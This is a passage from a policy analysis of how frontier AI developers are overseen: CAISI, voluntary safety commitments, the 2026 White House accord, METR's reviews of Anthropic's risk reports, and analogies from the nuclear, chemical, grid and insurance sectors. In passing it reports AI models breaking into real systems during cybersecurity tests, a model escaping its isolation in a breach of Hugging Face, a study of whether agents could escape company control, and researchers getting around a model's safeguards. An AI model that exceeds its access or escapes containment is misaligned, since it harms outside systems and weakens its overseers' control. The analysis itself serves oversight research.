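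It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with relevant expertise, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

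The objection is sound, although an error matters less in a voluntary scheme than it would if NSA could block a release. The proposal would fix part of the problem, because assessors from these centres could catch technical mistakes and would have no stake in a particular company's model. But NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would work for the same department as the agency they were checking. NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign networks, so it could have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. A reviewer from outside the department, perhaps one who reports to Congress, would be better placed to ask whether that interest had influenced a decision.

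### CAISI's budget, directors and silence

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as UK AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The whole budget would pay for at most ten moderately thorough audits of a frontier developer at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated. Computing is probably a small part of the expense, since one run on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars. Building a realistic test and hiring people who could otherwise work for the developers cost far more.

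CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026. The administration pushed Burns out after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned a few months later. Since then the head of NIST has also run CAISI. Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so a future administration could close it or change its purpose without new legislation.

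CAISI used to publish reports on how some AI systems had performed, but by August it had stopped, and members of Congress asked why. This is a loss for developers' customers, who could use the reports, and for researchers who wanted to check CAISI's methods. UK AISI has continued to publish test results and an account of its own accident.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer relationship with the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, which it needs. But the White House also negotiates with AI companies and has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. If CAISI criticised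 an Anthropic model, people could reasonably wonder whether politics had played a part, and they would have no published report to settle the question.

The Associated Press also quotes researchers who think the purpose of government testing has become unclear, because companies are now hiring their own outside evaluators. The government can still offer things private evaluators can't, such as classified knowledge. A company would probably also think harder before shutting out CAISI than before restricting or dismissing an evaluator it hired.

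### What does consent buy?

The best argument for voluntary testing is the access that developers have given. Anthropic showed government testers its list of known weaknesses and talked to them daily during critical phases. A company that expected a fine for each weakness would have had its lawyers review the list first. CAISI and UK AISI may benefit from having no power to penalise developers, as NASA does when it collects pilots' confidential reports.

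No statute has yet secured anything similar. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model and to fine a developer that refuses, but the power to fine is still new. A law can compel a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it would have trouble compelling the company's engineers to explain which parts of the safeguards they are least sure about.

A law could require developers to submit models while leaving the detailed work to cooperation. Tax inspectors, for example, have legal powers and still get a lot of cooperation. But a badly designed duty could make testing less useful, because a company that had to pass a test before release would have more reason to prepare its model for that particular test and to say as little as possible.

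Relying on consent also has drawbacks. A developer can choose which version to share and when, and can stop sharing. Government testers don't need the developers' money, but they need access to the next model, so they have some reason to soften their criticism of the current one. Governments can test models with public weights without consent. UK AISI has found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But once the weights are public, testers can do little except warn people.

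### What if the testers find a danger?

A tester that finds something alarming can tell the developer, which will usually have its own reasons to fix it. If the developer refuses, the tester can tell other agencies or warn the public. Publishing its findings is the strongest of these options for a body with no legal powers, but CAISI has stopped publishing them.

In June 2026 the US government showed that it had other leverage over developers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards meant to make it safe for the public, and researchers at Amazon found a way around some of them. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off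 for everyone. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) describes the order as the most sweeping action the government had ever taken to limit foreign access to an American company's frontier models.

Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models had similar ones. It had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders couldn't judge its claims because the government had published neither its evidence nor the standard it was applying. Anthropic told MeriTalk (*Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*) that it had received only verbal evidence. It supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts.

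The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks more actively. It added filters that block most uses of Amazon's method but also some harmless requests, and promised the government wider early access and information about misuse, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

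The order got results quickly, but export control is a crude way to deal with a flawed safeguard. It restricts foreigners' access, and an American criminal could use the flaw just as well. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling the same model to Americans. Researchers at another company, not government testers, found the flaw, so the episode is weak evidence of whether CAISI would have caught it.

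The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic may, however, affect what developers are willing to show CAISI. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the order would influence companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. Some will probably cooperate more, since they now know what the government can do if it is unhappy. Others may be less willing to point out their own weaknesses. NASA's reporting system has the advantage of being separate from the FAA, whereas CAISI is part of the department that issued the order.

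Congress could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which findings CAISI must pass to an agency with the power to act, and how long a developer has to fix a flaw before CAISI passes it on. Developers would then know the risk before they revealed a weakness, and CAISI would know what to do if a developer refused to fix one.

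## When do companies keep voluntary safety promises?

When a developer agrees to let CAISI test a model, CAISI knows whether the developer provided it. Public promises are usually harder to check. AI companies made such promises to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. It is too early to judge the latest ones, but the American chemical and nuclear industries have run voluntary safety programmes since the 1980s, and the nuclear one seems to have worked much better.

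### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House (2024) then called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments would last until regulations covered the same issues.

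In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on them. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

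The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual companies' scores.) Scores varied even more on individual questions.

| What the company does | Companies with public evidence of it (of 16) |
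|---|---|
| Reports its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Reports uses that the model isn't suited to | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Attacks its models to test for every type of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

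A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. Companies also have their own reasons to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable assets, so the low security score probably reflects a lack of disclosure as well as neglect. Still, for every security question, at least one company disclosed something.

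Some of the high scores are generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, often because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

It is also unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. Nobody was assigned to monitor the commitments, so the researchers recommend that future promises be precise, suit each company's business,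 and include a way for the public to check them, such as a report from each company after six months.

### The Seoul commitments

The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were narrower and, on paper, stronger. Sixteen companies signed at first and a few more joined later, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

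*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running comparison by METR, listed 12 companies with a published framework in December 2025, so several signatories still lacked one ten months after the deadline. Compliance was nevertheless better than the 2023 commitments would suggest, perhaps because anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. It is much harder to check whether a company would really stop work when its framework requires it.

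A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the third version of the company's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, such as delaying Mythos. A company may reasonably doubt that stopping would help if its rivals carried on. But the strongest Seoul promise was meant to make companies stop, and a company would lose most by stopping when its rivals were close behind.

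### The accord of September 2026

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both signed it on 29 September with Trump, Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but neither signed it. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

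The accord is one page long. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table combines the accord's text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, with the dates in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

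| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
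| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites Semafor's report that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. But the accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had checked anything.

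Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Each company sets those standards itself, so a company that sets low standards may find its audit easy to pass, as with the audits in Illinois.

The six reports may not be comparable either. The accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and the company doesn't have to publish their findings. A company faces no penalty if it misses a deadline or ignores a finding.

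Several of the measures were already in place when the companies signed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* criticizes the companies for spending September calling for binding federal oversight and then signing a much weaker accord. Its larger objection is that the accord leaves open the possibility of writing its four layers into law. The signatories would then have drafted a rule they already met, and smaller competitors would have to catch up unless the law exempted them.

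Existing controls don't always work, which is the best reason to want an outside check on them. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An internal team may find such a weakness, but the team works for the company that wants to use the model. The usefulness of the voluntary White House accord will depend heavily on what the auditors can see and whether they can speak freely.

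### What can an invited reviewer find?

Anthropic's work with METR gives some idea of what those auditors might do. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside METR's review of it. The report argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since written longer risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them.

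These reviews have included substantive criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to show much about the overall risk.

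METR's October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

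The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review broadly agreed with Anthropic, but it was still worth having because a reader of the public report could not have known this.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but they couldn't have found an incident that the report omitted. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. But the public can't tell from published reviews how often a company has vetoed publication.

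An outsider who asks for raw records can achieve more. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August, after gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticing that the first search had missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts without METR having to read anything, because preparing for an outside reader made it look at its records again. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

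METR had much better access for its next review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, and METR kept the right to reveal whether important findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to its threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. METR can publicly dispute whether a model has crossed the threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can settle the question or make the company act.

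In October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access as its own employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His warning about coverage seems fair, though six people can still find serious problems in the parts they review.

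Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape the companies' control. METR published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could have declined. Voluntary review can show that a company's reasoning is weak or its records incomplete, but it can't show much about companies that refuse, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse.

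### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1988 their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Its codes covered matters such as pollution, explosions and fires, transport, and emergency planning. Members graded their own progress, and the association published only combined results. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but had never done so when researchers first studied the programme closely.

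*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared companies that had joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, with companies that had not. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, and the study used these reports to track about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It estimated how much each facility polluted relative to others of similar size in the same industry, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

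Companies chose whether to join the association, so members and non-members may have differed in other ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants they studied fell by about 4% a year over the same period. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that programmes without real sanctions tend to attract heavier polluters, who gain most from looking responsible.

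The record on accidents is much better. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. Both papers are by the same researchers, cover the same years and account for companies choosing whether to join, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the different results.

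A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies that shared good advice on preventing explosions therefore had a strong interest in following it. If this explanation is right, AI developers will probably keep promises that protect their own secrets and customers more reliably than promises that mainly protect strangers.

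In the early 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Members choose and pay those auditors, so the arrangement has the same drawbacks as Gujarat's pollution audits before the experiment there. The studies above end in 2001 or earlier, so they can't show whether certification helped.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

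On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there noticed in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined.

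INPO's main tool is the peer inspection, which works like this:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a plant.
2. The team watches operators at work and in the simulator, follows maintenance jobs, and compares what it sees with INPO's criteria. These describe good practice, which is often stricter than the law.
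3. The team presents its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5.
4. The company has to say how it will fix each problem, and the next team checks.
5. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president shows the industry's chief executives how every plant has scored, by name.

The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed many of the people involved for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Executives told him how uncomfortable it was for their peers to see them at the bottom of the list. Those peers had reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The book's title refers to this shared danger.

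A poor rating also costs money. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up their own insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, partly to cover the cost of buying replacement power while a damaged reactor was shut. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, each helps pay for the others' accidents.

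INPO has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but NRC staff can read them. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator matters. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment for the company's board, which gave its criticism much more weight now that the reactors were earning nothing, and the company's two most senior executives left.

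American reactors have become much safer by most measures since INPO started. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 2000s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less often. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

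Researchers can't easily tell how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so they can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, companies replaced faulty equipment, and some of the worst plants closed. Operators gained decades of experience with the same machines, and once states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, a reactor that kept running made more money. Rees's evidence that INPO changed how managers behaved is good, but it comes mostly from interviews with people in the industry, and INPO's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its ratings against later events.

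INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years despite INPO visits and NRC inspections.

### How does the accord compare?

The comparison of Responsible Care and INPO is informal, because it covers only two programmes that differ in many ways. But the differences fit what the researchers observed, and most are easy to look for in the accord.

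| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The company | Visiting teams, partly from other operators | The company's own team, then an auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the results for each company? | The company | All the chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | The company's board committee |
| What does a poor result cost? | Nothing in practice | Higher premiums and embarrassment in front of peers | Nothing, unless the board acts |
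| Who can stop dangerous operations? | Environmental regulators, for breaches of the law | The NRC | No federal agency has a standing power designed for this |
| How much do the members compete? | A lot | Very little at first | Intensely |

The accord requires an external auditor, which puts it ahead of Responsible Care in the 1990s. METR's work with Anthropic suggests that even a lenient auditor who reads the internal records may find what the company has missed. But the AI companies' auditors will start with six different sets of controls and no agreed way to score them, whereas INPO's inspectors apply the same criteria to every plant, and most know the work from doing it themselves.

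Competition is a harder problem because it makes companies reluctant to share what they know. In the 1980s American electric utilities had regional monopolies, so a company lost nothing by showing another utility how it trained its operators. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies would be more reluctant to share because they compete. AI developers would be more reluctant still. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's safeguards would learn a lot about its models, so Anthropic would have good reason to refuse. Independent evaluators could inspect developers instead, as long as they used common criteria and shared only the ratings.

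AI companies have some of the shared interest that made INPO possible, and the accord followed months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. But every reactor operator belonged to INPO, while Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer are outside the accord, so any of them could release a risky model without breaking it.

The companies could also fill the gap in insurance themselves. Commercial insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. The utilities faced a similar problem in 1980 and set up their own insurer, and six of the richest companies in the world could do the same. A jointly owned insurer that charged more after a bad audit would give each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety, though, like any insurer, it could face losses too big to pay.

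The task force could make other improvements without a new law. It could ask each company to name its auditor and announce when the first assessment will finish. The signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to agree on common criteria and then share their results. Publishing a short summary of each audit would let the public see whether a company had kept its promise, which nobody could do reliably for the 2023 commitments.

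No voluntary agreement can supply the equivalent of the NRC. The accord seems to anticipate further steps, since it accepts that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until Congress does so, an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can report it to the company's directors, but if they decide to do nothing, the accord gives the auditor nobody else to tell.

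## How do voluntary standards and promises become binding?

Under the White House accord, directors may ignore a bad audit. Governments have made many similar arrangements binding, and rarely had to write the technical content themselves. The EU's presumption of conformity and the liability safe harbours in some American states give companies a legal reason to follow a standard that stays voluntary, while other methods make refusal illegal or expensive.

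### Boilers: engineers wrote the code and states adopted it

On 20 March 1905, a boiler explosion and fire killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911, so manufacturers faced the prospect of different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body with no power to impose rules, appointed a committee to write a common code and finished it by early 1915.

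States then made the code binding by referring to it in law. A legislature needs only a sentence requiring boilers to meet the ASME code, and an inspector can then shut down a boiler that doesn't. Nearly every state has done this.

The first code limited the pressure at which a boiler could run:

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

Here TS is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the shell, E the strength of its joints as a fraction of the plate's, R the shell's inside radius, and FS a safety factor, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. A half-inch shell with a 30-inch radius, made of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch and with joints 80% as strong as the plate, could run at up to about 147 pounds per square inch. The code also specified materials and methods of construction, so states that adopted it were adopting design rules. This was reasonable because engineers could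 calculate roughly when a boiler would burst, whereas nobody has a similar formula for an AI model.

US federal agencies may adopt only a specific edition of a private standard, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it too. A legislature could adopt all future editions in advance, but that would let a private committee change the law.

A committee with that much influence can abuse it. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which made safety controls for boilers, had a vice-president on an ASME subcommittee. The company and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a question asking ASME whether a certain kind of control met its code, and the chairman then helped write the answer. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to persuade customers that a control made by Hydrolevel, a small rival, was unsafe. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under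 competition law. A government that adopts an AI standard should therefore also ask who will interpret the standard.

### The electric grid: industry writes the rules and a regulator approves them

American utilities set up a reliability council after a large blackout in 1965. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote standards that utilities followed voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility had not trimmed. The utility's alarm software had failed, and the fault spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's policies and recommended making the standards compulsory.

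Congress made the US power grid's voluntary reliability standards binding through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. The Commission can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, but can't write one itself. An approved standard binds every company that runs part of the main grid. NERC audits these companies and can fine them, subject to the Commission's review.

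The first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, almost four years after the 2003 blackout. One standard sets a minimum distance between trees and high-voltage lines, which an inspector can measure. Florida Power & Light later agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout. The 2005 law forbids NERC from using a standard to make a company build new power stations or lines.

Christopher Covino, writing for CEPA, proposes the same arrangement for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by several leading developers, could grow into the body that writes and enforces standards, under a technically competent government agency. Covino expects developers to prefer the status quo, but thinks they might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. Republicans who oppose a new regulator might accept it too, since some of them sponsored a similar bill for water utilities.

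Covino concedes that the grid's system took decades to develop. NERC had been writing standards for more than 30 years before they became law, and utilities could all recognise a blackout. The AI companies that signed the accord are only starting to write minimum internal standards, and they compete much harder than utilities did. An agency overseeing an AI version of NERC would probably need the power to write standards itself if the industry kept producing weak ones.

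### Buying only from firms that comply

A government can also bind companies through its contracts. Since the end of 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. At first, the Defense Department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they met the requirements.

The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows the weakness of that system. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told it that its real score was −142. It corrected the figure only in June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment.

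The department's replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. The department scheduled outside certification to become a condition of many contracts involving more sensitive information, starting in November 2026. Government staff assess the contractors on the most sensitive programmes. A contractor without the right certificate can't win the contract. Contractors choose and pay their certifiers, though, so the programme has one of the flaws that Gujarat fixed in its pollution audits.

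Cybersecurity requirements for defense contractors cover how a contractor protects its computers, while other parts of the contract cover the design of its missiles or software. The government could similarly refuse to buy from AI developers that don't protect their model weights or haven't had an outside evaluation.

CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI is an early step in this direction. It should help agencies compare products, but evaluating a model is different from refusing to buy one that does badly. To make the tests binding in practice, the purchasing agency would have to require a minimum result in its contracts.

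The government already uses purchasing to influence AI for reasons other than safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A bill introduced in October 2026, the China FIREWALL Act, would block agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk. An administration can change its purchasing conditions faster than Congress can change a law, so a safety condition might not outlast the president who imposed it. Purchasing also has no effect on a company that doesn't want government customers, and little effect on a model that a developer uses only internally.

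### Insurers that ask for proof

An insurer can require a customer to follow a standard, or charge more if the customer doesn't. The insurance contract makes the requirement binding, and a customer that lies about meeting it can lose its cover. American boiler insurers were inspecting boilers decades before ASME wrote its code.

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told Travelers in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers found that the company had used it only to protect its firewall. Travelers sued to cancel the policy, and the company agreed to the cancellation. Cyber insurers had begun to require multi-factor authentication after heavy losses to ransomware, so insurers can enforce a specific precaution when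 they can see that it would have prevented claims.

Insurance has had less effect on AI. The company behind AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, also offers insurance for them, so a developer can use one set of tests to get both. But many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI gives its customers no reason to meet a standard. This may change as claims accumulate and insurers learn which precautions work, although they would still have little evidence about catastrophes.

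### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company doesn't have to promise anything about privacy or safety, but if it does, breaking the promise can be illegal.

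In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several promises about privacy. For example, Facebook had let users restrict information to their friends, but apps those friends used could still collect it. Facebook settled by accepting a 20-year order. The FTC later accused it of violating the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The same law could apply to a developer that promised to test every new model for biological dangers and then released one untested. The case would be harder than Facebook's, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may never have considered whether it could help a terrorist. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The large penalties come when a company breaks an order it has already accepted.

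Using consumer law this way also puts companies that make specific promises at greater legal risk than rivals that promise nothing. Companies can respond by making vaguer promises or by rewriting a promise before they break it.

### California and New York: publish a framework and follow it

A disclosure statute avoids some of these problems by making every large developer publish its promises. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their heaviest duties on companies above the revenue and computing thresholds that Illinois later used.

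*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that New York copied California's wording on frameworks. The frameworks' required contents are close to those in the Illinois Act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. As in Illinois, a company must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. The company decides what its framework promises, but breaking the framework is then an offence.

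The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish documents of this kind. California and New York have now attached penalties to them. The two states' laws differ mainly in what companies must tell officials.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
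| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of the risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months |
| Other duties | Protect whistleblowers and give staff a way to report concerns | Disclose the company's main owners and renew the statement every two years |
| Can officials add requirements? | No, but a state department recommends changes each year | Yes, the new office can write regulations |
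| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

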